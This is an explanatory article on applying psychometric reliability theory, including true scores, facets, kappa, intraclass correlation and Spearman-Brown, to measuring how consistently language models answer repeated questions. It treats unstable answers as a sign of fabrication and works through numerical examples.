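# Applying reliability theory to the consistency of language model answers

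## What reliability means, and why unstable answers suggest fabrication

Psychometrics is the science of measuring people's knowledge, abilities and traits with tests. One of its central concepts is reliability, which Livingston (2018) describes in *Test Reliability* as the consistency of scores across testing occasions, editions of a test and raters. Psychologists and statisticians developed the theory for human examinees, who usually take a test once or twice. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models also give different answers when someone repeats a question, and the differences may reveal that a model has made up an answer.

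Suppose someone asks a model on what date a small town's public library opened, and it answers 4 May 1911. Asked again in a new conversation, it answers 12 September 1908, and three more attempts give 21 June 1923, 1 March 1897 and 30 October 1906. It states each date confidently. The library opened only once, so we know without looking anything up that at least four of the five dates are wrong. We might also infer that the model has no information about the library and made up all five, but that is a claim about where the answers came from, and it could be wrong.

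In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Part of their explanation is that birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others. They expect a model fresh from its initial training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear there exactly once. The other part is that most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point and never lose one. Developers who tune their models to such tests may be rewarding guesswork.

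### How a model produces an answer

A model's guess should come out differently each time because of the way the model writes. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates the probability of each possible next token given all the text before it, which Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) write as P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) in *Large language model psychometrics*. That text includes the user's question and whatever part of the answer the model has already written. The software then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). The chosen token is added to the text and the calculation starts again, so an early draw limits the later ones. For example, once the model has written "19" as the start of a year, it can no longer give 1897 as the answer.

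Temperature controls how often less likely candidates are drawn. At temperature τ, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three candidate years have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, they have about 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches 0, the leading candidate's probability approaches 100%, and sampling becomes greedy decoding. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so a new seed means new draws. A run is one generation of an answer to one exact prompt.

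In practice, a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes commercial services whose answers still differ at that setting. According to a passage from the lab quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the main reason is that server load varies, which changes how many requests are processed together. The size of this batch can alter the rounding in the arithmetic enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

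When the answer to a question appears in thousands of documents, as with the capital of France, training leads a model to assign nearly all the probability to one answer, and sampling returns it run after run. For the opening date of an obscure library, the probability may be spread across dozens of plausible dates, so each run gives a different one. A single answer looks the same in both cases, but repeating the question reveals the spread. According to *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by OATML, a machine learning group at Oxford, a key test of whether a model has made something up for no reason is whether its answer changes with the random seed.

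The reasoning can fail because it assumes that missing knowledge always spreads the probability out and that nothing else does. A model that doesn't know the date might still overwhelmingly favour 1 January 1900, because its training text is full of such dates. An ambiguous question can spread the probability out just as much as missing knowledge can.

### Observed score, true score and error

Classical test theory, the oldest formal treatment of repeated measurement in psychology, gives these ideas a precise form. Its basic equation is

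X = T + E,

where X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. Traub and Rowley (1991), in *Understanding Reliability*, introduce it with an imaginary student who takes the same mathematics test over and over, and whose mathematics stays the same throughout. The scores still scatter a little, through guessing, mood, slips in marking and luck. The student's true score is the average of all these scores, and the error on any one occasion is the distance from that average.

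The library answers fit the same scheme if we treat the year as the score. The five years average 1909, which is an estimate of T, and the errors are +2, −1, +14, −12 and −3. They add up to zero, as errors around an average always do. Suppose the library actually opened in 1934. The calculation doesn't use the actual opening date, and the "true" score of 1909 is 25 years off. A thousand more runs would make the estimate of T more precise but wouldn't correct this kind of error.

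Lee and Harris (2025), in the reference chapter *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define a true score as the expected value of the observed scores over replications of the measurement. They reject what psychometricians call the platonic reading, in which the true score is the very thing the test is meant to measure. The word "true" has long misled people. The idea came to psychology from astronomy in 1888, when the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed treating examiners' marks as astronomers treated their sightings of a planet, with the average standing for the true value. But a planet has a position whether or not anyone observes it, whereas a true score exists only as the average of the observations. Lee and Harris add that the investigator decides what counts as a replication, so the same examinee has more than one possible true score. A language model may therefore have one true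 score when the same question is repeated word for word and another when it is paraphrased each time.

A mistake that never varies is therefore part of T. If five runs all date a bridge to 1887, but the builders finished it in 1878, then T is 1887 and every measurement error is zero, although every answer is nine years out. Traub and Rowley give the example of a student who is good at taking tests and so consistently scores higher than their learning warrants. They say the student has a high true score, and they count the excess as bias, not measurement error. In an example from *Recent Proposals to Estimate Transient Error Within the Classical Test Theory Tradition* (2006), someone accidentally counts the practice questions towards the total. Nearly everyone gets these right, so the unearned points become part of everybody's true score. People usually try to remove errors by averaging, but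 according to the online textbook chapter Individual Psychometrics' *Reliability*, "Averaging does nothing to correct persistently wrong answers."

Reliability itself is a statement about a whole set of scores. Because errors average out to zero whatever the true score, they are uncorrelated with true scores, and the variances add:

variance of X = variance of T + variance of E.

Reliability is the share of the total that comes from true scores:

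reliability = variance of T / variance of X.

Reliability lies between 0, when all the differences between scores are error, and 1, when none are. With Traub and Rowley's figures, an observed variance of 100 might consist of 90 parts true variance and 10 parts error, or 40 parts true variance and 60 parts error. The reliability is 0.9 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. A single round of testing cannot show which case holds, so someone has to measure again.

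There are several ways to estimate reliability. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between scores when the same people take the same test twice. Parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between scores on two versions of a test that have different questions but cover the same material at the same difficulty. Internal-consistency reliability needs only one sitting, since it treats the questions as repeated measurements and measures how closely their scores correlate. Each method lets different things vary, and so counts different things as error. Classical theory puts all of this error into a single term, E, while generalizability theory divides it by source (Brennan, *Generalizability Theory*).

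### Why a reliable answer can be false

Validity, the other main requirement of a measurement, means that the scores reflect what the tester wants to know. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, illustrates the difference between reliability and validity with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. It is reliable because its readings are consistent, but it is not valid because they are wrong. A thermometer whose readings vary randomly is neither reliable nor valid.

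According to Lee and Harris, bias can reduce validity but does not affect reliability. Their account also implies that if the bias differs from case to case, and an analyst includes this variation in the calculation, it counts as true-score variance and raises reliability. For example, a model might answer a hundred questions repeatedly, scoring 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and get the same fifty right and the same fifty wrong in every run. All the variance is then between questions and none between runs, so the reliability is a perfect 1, even though half of the model's answers are false.

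Stanford AIMS Lab calls reliability necessary for validity, which supports the inference that unstable answers suggest fabrication. Answers that change with the seed cannot all be reports of one fact. The principle does not support the reverse inference, that consistent answers are true. Even the inference from instability is limited when applied to a single question. A model that names the correct date in four runs out of five and a wrong one in the other probably has some information about the date.

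### When the examinee is a model

Psychometricians define the true score using an experiment they have never been able to carry out. In 1959 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld imagined repeatedly asking a Mr Brown whether he was in favour of the United Nations, washing his brain before each repetition. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, whose 1968 book gave classical test theory its standard form, adopted the story because they had no real procedure to use instead. People who take a test twice learn from it, tire of it, or repeat answers they remember. Traub and Rowley describe the usual workaround, which is to test a large group at least twice and use the differences to estimate the typical size of the error across the group. This provides little information about how much one person's scores would vary.

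A language model closely resembles Mr Brown, the imagined person who is asked the same question repeatedly and has his memory of it erased each time. A new conversation contains no trace of the previous one, provided that the user has switched off any feature that carries information over. Anyone can therefore ask a model the same question fifty times in an afternoon and observe directly how much its answers vary, whereas human testing can only approximate this variation by using a group. This is why researchers can apply a theory about groups of examinees to a single doubtful date. Each repetition needs a new conversation because, within the same one, the next answer depends partly on the earlier ones, and the model may simply repeat them, much like an examinee who remembers the first sitting.

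In another respect the model is a less dependable subject than Mr Brown, because the company that runs it may replace or adjust it without notice and keep the same name. Stanford AIMS Lab lists this version drift among the sources of inconsistency in AI evaluation. If the model gives one date for the library in March and another in June, the cause may be random sampling or a change of model. In the theory's terms, a new version can change T itself, as happens when an examinee looks up the answers between two sittings. Repeats that stand in for Mr Brown should therefore be close together in time and come from a version the user can identify.

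Ye and colleagues also point out that when people are tested, testers generally assume the person is fairly stable and blame an inconsistent result on the test. With a model, a changed answer may come from a badly written question, randomness in the model's answers, or both, and the change alone does not show which.

### Fabrication, stable error and instability

Instability is an observable change in the model's answer when the question is essentially the same. Fabrication concerns an answer's origin, and occurs when the model states something specific as fact without knowledge to support it. A stable error is the same wrong answer in all or nearly all repeats.

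These categories overlap. The five library dates, if the inference is right, are both unstable and fabricated. A model that defaults to 1 January 1900 for every obscure opening date produces stable errors that are also fabricated. The wrong date for the bridge might instead be a mistake that many websites copied from one another and the model learned, which would make it a stable error but not a fabrication. A fabricated answer can also be correct by luck.

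Not everyone classifies errors this way. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a *Nature* article by members of the Oxford group (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), uses "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change the answer. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the correct variant of the protein KRAS, G12C, and sometimes G12D. The article excludes consistent errors learned from faulty training data, false statements made in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, because these have different causes.

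Defining confabulations as answers that vary is a sensible way to mark out a research problem, but it makes a symptom part of the definition, so nobody can ask how often made-up answers stay the same. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* starts instead from an answer given without sufficient knowledge, and treats arbitrary or inconsistent answers as the result. Defining fabrication by the missing knowledge alone lets researchers test whether it is linked to instability.

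Researchers usually grade this kind of check by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the check ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

AUROC grades a detector by which answers are right and wrong, because an experimenter can check whether an answer is correct but not whether the model made it up. It is therefore an indirect measure of how well the detector finds fabrication. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the errors in their own evaluation include consistent mistakes that their method is not suited to catch. The detector loses credit for missing learned mistakes that repeating the question cannot reveal, and for flagging lucky guesses, even though the model did make those answers up.

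## Choosing what counts as a repeat and how answers are scored

Before asking a model anything, anyone measuring instability has to decide what the scores should distinguish, what may change from one repeat to the next, and how to turn written answers into data. These decisions can change whether the same model looks consistent or erratic.

### Questions or models

The object of measurement is whatever the tester wants to tell apart using the scores. In educational testing it is usually the examinees, although Brennan notes that it can also be whole classes. With language models it is usually either questions or models. Questions are the object when a tester is looking for one model's doubtful answers. If the tester wants to rank models instead, the models are the object and the questions become part of the measuring conditions.

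The result can reverse depending on whether the scores are used to compare questions or models. Suppose three models each answer about 60 of 100 questions correctly, and get nearly the same 60 right in every run. The scores separate easy questions from hard ones very reliably, but they hardly separate the models.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) takes models as the object and tests whether a model's position in a safety comparison would hold with a different benchmark or scaffold, the software that surrounds the model. The coefficient was only 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, and with just five models its 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.879. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats the model and the prompt as conditions and each pairing of a scoring task with a transcript as the object, because developers cannot control which pairing comes up. Similar reasoning suits factual questions,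 because the user brings the question but the tester could have chosen another wording or drawn another run.

### One respondent or many

Reliability coefficients for human tests are calculated from a sample of people, and researchers disagree about what the equivalent sample would be for a language model. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary somewhat, or a population in which each answer comes from a different individual. They found published work that made each assumption.

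How a coefficient treats variation between runs depends on whether the respondent is the model or a single run. If the model that gave five dates for the library is one respondent, the differences between the dates are error and lower the reliability, but if each run is a new respondent, they are real differences between respondents and raise it. A high coefficient would then mean only that each run keeps to its own date when the tester asks again in the same conversation.

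Researchers who take the population view usually create respondents by adding a persona to the prompt, for example by telling the model to answer as an introvert. Sühr and colleagues needed personas because the answers otherwise varied too little for their statistical analysis, even at higher temperatures. But the coefficient then depends partly on how different the researcher makes the personas. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, instead treat each model as an individual. They leave out the usual measures of internal consistency, on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to assemble a proper sample of models.

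Many different models can also serve as the sample. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire. Between 81% and 90% of the variation between models came from a tendency to choose one end of the scale regardless of the item's content, compared with 9% to 16% among people. Five models gave the same number for every item. This tendency makes a model's answers agree with one another, so a questionnaire whose items are all scored in the same direction can have high reliability while measuring little else.

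The individual view fits best for finding fabricated answers, because the user is relying on one model and wants to know whether it would give the same answer to this question again. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) uses this design for personality. People retake the questionnaire after an interval such as two weeks, whereas a single model completes it several times independently in the same environment.

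### Facets and the universe of admissible observations

A facet is a set of similar conditions under which the tester could have taken the measurement. The table lists the facets that matter most for factual answers.

| Facet | Two conditions that could replace each other | What a changed answer may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Run | The same prompt, sent twice | Random sampling or small computational differences |
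| Wording | "When did the library open?" and "What was the library's opening date?" | Sensitivity to phrasing, or a paraphrase that altered the question |
| Option order | "Yes or no?" and "No or yes?" | A preference for one position in the list |
| Language | English and Chinese | Uneven knowledge across languages, or a loose translation |
| Date or version | March and June | A model that the company has replaced or adjusted |
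| Judge | Two people or programs scoring the same answer | A dispute about scoring, since the answer itself is the same |

The universe of admissible observations is the set of conditions that the investigator would accept. In Brennan's example, an investigator called Mary Smith decides which essay topics and raters she will accept. An investigator who wanted only high school teachers as raters would have little use for Smith's results, though the results would not be wrong. Similarly, a tester who accepts any clear English version of the library question would have a larger universe if they also accepted Chinese versions.

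Leaving out a facet, such as language, can hide instability. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) had nine models each answer seven psychological questionnaires five times in Chinese and five times in English. The repeats agreed closely, but the models' profiles differed between the two languages. Repeating the questionnaires only in English would have missed that difference.

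Two facets are crossed if every condition of one occurs with every condition of the other. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate the same 100,000-plus words five times each, so words and models are crossed. This let them distinguish a model that rates everything high from a model that rates particular words unusually. A facet is nested if each of its conditions occurs with only one condition of another facet. Wordings are nested within questions if each question has its own paraphrases, but crossed with them if the tester puts every question into the same set of templates. Runs are nested within the exact prompt, because the third run of one prompt has no special connection to the third run of another.

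Nesting and missing repeats limit which sources of variation an analyst can separate. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyzes results in which most combinations of task, model and scaffold had no independent repeat. The analysis therefore could not distinguish an effect specific to one combination from chance variation in its single run. A tester who sends each wording once has the same problem, and needs to run some exact prompts at least twice to solve it.

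The tester must also decide whether each facet is random or fixed. A facet is random if the conditions in the study stand for a larger set, and fixed if they are the only ones of interest. In Brennan's example, two raters mark each person's essays on three topics. From the same data, the coefficient is 0.74 if the topics could have been different and 0.88 if every future test will use the same three. The higher figure applies only to those three topics.

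Treating a random facet as fixed is an old mistake. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) cites a 1973 warning by the psychologist Herbert Clark. An experimenter who finds that people do better on a few nouns than on a few verbs may conclude that nouns are easier in general, even though different words could have given the opposite result. Five paraphrases of a question are also a small sample, and other paraphrases could give a different result.

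Whether a facet is random or fixed should depend on how people will use the model. Wording is random for a chatbot, whose users phrase questions in their own words, but fixed for an application that always inserts the question into one template. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automatic essay scoring, holds the training seed fixed because an examination body would use a single trained copy of the system. A chatbot usually makes new random draws for every answer, so the run should nearly always be a random facet. At least one facet must be random because, as Brennan points out, fixing all of them makes the measurement error zero by definition.

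### When two wordings ask the same question

Two wordings are equivalent if they set the same task about the same facts, ask for the answer in the same format, and share a scoring key. "When did the library open?" and "In what year did the library open?" are not equivalent, because the first calls for a full date and the second for only a year. "When was the library founded?" is an even worse match, because a town may found a library years before opening it, and a model that gives different dates for the two events may be right both times.

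*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) describes a test of whether GPT-4 could work out what a character in a story believes. The model's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when a one-word change put an object on a box instead of in it. Lin cites this as evidence that the model relied on superficial cues, and it may well be. But an object on a box is in plain view, so the character's belief may change too, which means the result shows a failure of reasoning but doesn't measure instability.

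Jung and colleagues checked that their rephrased questions were equivalent to the originals more carefully than most studies do. They tested 17 models on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. GPT-5 drafted a rephrased version of each item, and two researchers, one with a background in psychology and the other a native English speaker, reviewed the drafts separately before agreeing on a final text. The team also gave both versions to 144 people in the United States, because even a careful paraphrase may change some people's answers. Each model answered each item separately, under five random seeds, and the team measured consistency as the share of answers that stayed exactly the same.

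Most models passed this test. Four fell below the range of human consistency, all on the racism questionnaire, and two of them did so under every seed. But the standard was generous, since a model failed only if its consistency was low enough to be an outlier among the human results. Llama 3.3 70B passed on the sexism questionnaire even though it repeated only 41% of its answers. The measure counts even a small change, such as from "slightly agree" to "somewhat agree", as a different answer.

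Reversing the order of the answer options lowered consistency more. The wording and meaning of each option stayed the same, so consistency should have been close to 100%. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 27%. On the racism questionnaire, Gemma 3 1B kept none of its answers when the order was reversed, but all of them when "Your answer:" became "Your answer?". We would expect this pattern from a model that chooses an option by its position, regardless of its content.

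The punctuation change had little effect on most models, which usually kept at least three quarters of their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. On the morality questionnaire, it kept 62% of its answers after rephrasing, 62% after reversal and 67% after the punctuation change. A question mark is unlikely to matter nearly as much as a new sentence, so much of the inconsistency was probably ordinary variation between runs. Testers also need to repeat the unchanged prompt to measure that variation.

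*Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2025) measures how consistently a model sorts texts into categories, such as whether a Republican or a Democrat wrote a tweet. The model classifies each of up to 500 texts 30 times with the same prompt. The score is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

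A separate program then writes ten paraphrases of the prompt at each of 25 temperatures from 0.1 to 5.0. The paraphrases differ more from the original as the temperature rises. The model classifies the texts three times with each paraphrase. The final part of the prompt, which specifies the answer format, never changes, so differences in format instructions cannot cause the disagreement.

With GPT-3.5, most tasks scored above 0.8 when the prompt stayed the same. Scores generally fell as the paraphrases moved further from the original, and on some tasks they fell even at low temperatures, where the paraphrases were still close to it. At high temperatures the program may produce garbled prompts, so a low score there is weak evidence about the model. Barrie and colleagues therefore advise researchers to read any version that scores below 0.8 to check that it keeps the original meaning. Checking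 every version before the test would be safer, because someone who reads only the low-scoring ones will discard bad paraphrases only if they lowered agreement.

Testers can also try each wording on questions that the model answers correctly every time. If one template changes those answers as well, the template is probably at fault.

### Turning answers into data

A coefficient needs scores or categories, and a model produces sentences. The tester can score each answer as correct or incorrect, record whether two answers have the same meaning, or extract a number. These methods can disagree about whether the model has been consistent. Suppose again that the library opened in 1934:

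| Two answers to the same question | Scored for correctness | Compared by meaning | Scored as a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4 May 1911" and "12 September 1908" | Agree, since both are wrong | Disagree | 3 years apart |
| "4 May 1911" and "It opened on May 4th, 1911" | Agree, since both are wrong | Agree | Identical |
| "4 May 1911" and "1911" | Agree, since both are wrong | Depends on the rule for less precise answers | Identical |
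| "4 May 1911" and "I don't know" | Depends on how "I don't know" is scored | Disagree | No value for the second |

The first row matters most for detecting fabrication. A model that invents a new date for every answer scores zero for correctness each time, so its scores don't vary even though its answers do. Correctness scores suit a tester measuring how dependable a model's accuracy is, but detecting invented answers requires comparing their meanings, which also works when nobody knows the right answer. Scoring answers as years or other numbers preserves the size of a disagreement but can make unrelated guesses look close. A model that guesses 1908 and 1911 may know no more about the library than one that guesses 1850 and 1960.

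"I don't know" needs its own category. If the tester scores it as wrong, it counts the same as an invented date, although the model has stated nothing false. A model that gives this response every time is also perfectly stable. Leaving the response out can be just as misleading. If a model responds "I don't know" in seven runs out of ten and gives 1911 in the other three, dropping the seven makes it look perfectly consistent. It is better to report both how often the model gave an answer and how well those answers agreed.

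Missing answers are rarely random. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures*, refusals and answers that fitted none of the options formed patterns related to the language and the company behind the model. Testers should record refusals and formatting errors separately from admissions of ignorance. When Barrie and colleagues asked for numerical codes, the model sometimes wrote a sentence naming the topic instead, so the scores made it look much less stable than it was. Every wording of a prompt should make it equally acceptable for the model to say it doesn't know, because demanding a date encourages the model to guess.

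Rescaling can also erase differences. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compares models' preferences across several measuring instruments and standardizes the scores within each one. This sets the overall differences between models to zero, so a reliability coefficient for those differences would also be zero, whatever the models answered.

Another language model often does the scoring, and this judge's scores can be consistent but poor. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge scored 20 responses twice and its scores did not change. The coefficient was 1.000, and would have been however poor the scores were. The paper also recommends varying the wording of the judge's instructions, because anyone who uses a judge normally commits to one version. The tester should save the original answers and have the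 judge score the same text each time, so that a changed score can't be due to a changed answer.

### Keeping the repeats separate

Some repeats are only stored copies of an earlier answer. Lin distinguishes two kinds of caching, which means storing earlier work to save time. Prompt caching stores the processed question, but the model still generates a new answer, so it does no harm. Response caching stores the answer and returns it again, so fifty apparent runs may contain only one generated answer. Lin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic did not cache responses themselves at the time of writing, but a researcher's own software, or a service between the researcher and the model, might. Lin suggests disabling such a cache or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. Disabling it is better, because an identifier makes each prompt slightly different.

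Each new wording, like each repeat, needs a new conversation. Sühr and colleagues compared asking each questionnaire item in a new conversation with including all the earlier items and answers in the prompt. With personas, Llama 2's answers were more strongly related to one another when the prompt included the earlier ones. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares sending a questionnaire in one request with splitting it across several, and treats any shift in the scores as an effect of presentation. Lin advises against using chat websites for this work because they may carry over memories or custom instructions and often do not let the user choose an exact version of the model.

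Silent updates are harder to rule out, so testers should save the date, settings, exact prompt and full answer for every run. They should also send the different wordings in random order. If they send one wording on Monday and another on Friday, the effect of an update on Wednesday will look like an effect of wording. Sending some of the first prompts again at the end gives a rough check of whether the model has changed.

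## Measuring agreement when the same question is asked again

The simplest method is to repeat a question exactly, so that only the run varies. With human examinees, testers usually report test-retest reliability as the correlation between two sets of scores. But a uniform shift doesn't affect the correlation, which is still 1 if every score rises by two points at the second sitting. A model update between sittings could cause such a shift, so comparing the answers themselves is safer.

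### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of pairs of answers that match. Suppose a model dates a library to 1911 in three runs out of five and to 1908 and 1923 in the other two. Five runs make ten pairs, and three of the ten match, so the agreement is 30%. If we know the probability of each answer, the expected agreement is the sum of the squared probabilities. For three years with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the expected agreement is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, or 46%.

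Raw agreement can be misleading when a question has few possible answers. A model that picks "yes" or "no" at random will agree with itself half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement we would expect by chance, given how often each answer occurs in each run. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for anything worse. If a model says "yes" to 90% of questions in both runs, chance alone produces agreement on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44.

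Correcting for chance agreement hardly matters for open questions such as dates. A date given for one library will rarely match a date given for another, so chance agreement is close to zero and kappa is close to raw agreement. An exception is a model that answers 1 January 1900 to every question. Its observed and chance agreement are both 1, so kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

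When the answers are ratings, plain kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that weighted kappa estimates the intraclass correlation if the weights grow with the square of the gap.

### The intraclass correlation for right and wrong answers

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the variance between the objects of measurement, here questions, divided by the total variance. When the tester scores answers as right (1) or wrong (0), the ICC has a simple formula.

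Let p be the probability that the model answers a particular question correctly in any one run. Over many runs the average score is p, which is therefore the question's true score. A correct answer is 1 − p above this average and happens with probability p. A wrong answer is p below it and happens with probability 1 − p. The variance between runs is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This is zero if the model is always right or always wrong, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5. Averaging it over all the questions gives the error variance. The true-score variance is the variance of p from question to question, so

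ICC = Var(p) / [Var(p) + mean of p(1 − p)].

The Stanford AIMS Lab derives the same noise term for tests that compare models. In those tests, differences in difficulty between questions lower the reliability of a single response, whereas here the tester wants to detect them.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. The model always gets 60 of them right (p = 1), gets 20 right half the time (p = 0.5) and always gets 20 wrong (p = 0). Two runs agree on the 80 settled questions and, on average, on half of the other 20, so their expected agreement is 90%. The mean of p is 0.7 and the mean of p² is 0.65, so Var(p) is 0.65 − 0.49 = 0.16. Only the 20 uncertain questions contribute error, and the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The ICC is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.05), or 0.76.

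Kappa gives the same result. With 70% of answers right in each run, chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.76. The two measures are always equal for right/wrong scores if both runs have the same expected accuracy.

The ICC can also be understood without variances, as the difference between two probabilities. In this example, a question that the model answers correctly in the first run has a 93% chance of a correct answer in the second, while a question it first gets wrong has a 17% chance. The difference is 76 percentage points, so the ICC is 0.76.

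In practice nobody knows p, but two runs are enough for a rough estimate of the ICC. Two runs disagree on a question with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the disagreement rate estimates the error variance. The total variance is the accuracy multiplied by one minus the accuracy. If the runs disagree on 10% of questions and the accuracy is 70%, the estimated ICC is 1 − 0.05/0.21, or about 0.76. Calculating Var(p) directly from each question's share of correct answers in a few runs tends to overestimate it, because chance makes those shares more spread out than the real probabilities.

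### Averaging runs and putting an error bar on a score

Averaging several runs reduces the error. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k runs from the reliability ρ of one:

ρₖ = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

With ρ = 0.76 and k = 5, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.94 for the average of five runs. The variances give the same result. Averaging five independent runs divides the error variance by five, from 0.05 to 0.01, while the true-score variance stays at 0.16, so the reliability is 0.16/0.17, or 0.94. The formula was designed for lengthening tests. In an example from the Stanford AIMS Lab, a 50-question test with a reliability of 0.80 reaches 0.89 with 100 questions and 0.94 with 200.

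The formula holds only if the runs are independent and equally reliable. Repeating the same wording also doesn't reduce any error caused by that wording.

The standard error of measurement (SEM) expresses the error in the units of the score:

SEM = standard deviation of observed scores × √(1 − reliability).

On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and the reliability is 0.90, the standard error of measurement (SEM) is about 1.6 points. For the right/wrong example, the SEM is √0.05, or about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the error is 0 for 80 of the questions and 0.5 for the other 20, so the SEM doesn't match the error on any single question.

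### Why an easier test can look less reliable

Now suppose the same model takes an easier test, on which it always gets 90 questions right and gets the other 10 right half the time. Two runs agree on 95% of the questions, more than before, but the ICC falls to 0.47.

| | First test | Easier test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 95% |
| Agreement between two runs | 90% | 95% |
| Variance between questions | 0.16 | 0.0225 |
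| Error variance | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| ICC of one run | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| SEM of one run | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Reliability of a five-run average | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The error variance has halved, because half as many questions are uncertain. But the variance between questions has fallen to about a seventh, mostly because the easier test has no questions that the model always gets wrong. The ICC depends on the ratio of the two, so it falls even though the answers have become more consistent. The tester would need 18 runs on the easier test to match the reliability of five runs on the first.

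Raw agreement estimates how often a second run would give the same result on similar questions. The ICC is better for identifying questions the model can't answer dependably. On the easier test, one wrong answer is weak evidence that a question is one of these, since the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly next time. The SEM provides an error bar and can be compared across tests that use the same scale. An ICC is hard to interpret without the accuracy or the spread of the scores.

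All the figures in the table come from right/wrong scores. If the model invented a new date every time it was wrong, comparing answers by meaning would cut agreement on the first test from 90% to 65%. The 20 questions the model always gets wrong would go from perfect agreement to none. A tester looking for fabrication needs to know how often the answers to each question agree in meaning, or their entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread.

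### How much answers vary in practice

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires, sending one item per request at a temperature of 1. Three items happened to appear twice in identical prompts, which made a small retest possible. The models gave usable answers both times in 139 of the 150 cases. The two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of these, and their correlation was .55.

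Averages over many items were much steadier. Another 35 items appeared in two questionnaires with the same response scale. Plisiecki and colleagues averaged each model's answers to these items in each questionnaire, and the two averages correlated at .915 across the models. The Spearman-Brown formula would predict about .98 for 35 interchangeable repeats with a correlation of .55. But 35 different items are not interchangeable, the surrounding instructions may have differed, and three items are a weak basis for any prediction. The higher correlation also measures something different, which is how well models keep their positions relative to one another on this set of items. A model can keep its position while changing many of its individual answers.

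Coarser scores look more stable when a question is repeated. In *Can Cities Have Personalities?* (2026), GPT-6 completed a personality assessment of Tokyo 18 times. Individual ratings matched exactly in 85.4% of 1,075 comparisons and came within one point in 98.7%, while the overall personality type was the same in all 18 runs. Twelve of the later sessions returned the same 24 scores. The cause is unknown, but cached responses would produce the same pattern.

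Models that judge other models' work have been tested more thoroughly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task, and also score each answer from 1 to 10, 50 times. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that differ from the majority verdict for the same task, averaged 13.6% but varied widely between tasks. Each judge had a flip rate of zero on eight or more tasks and above 20% on eight others.

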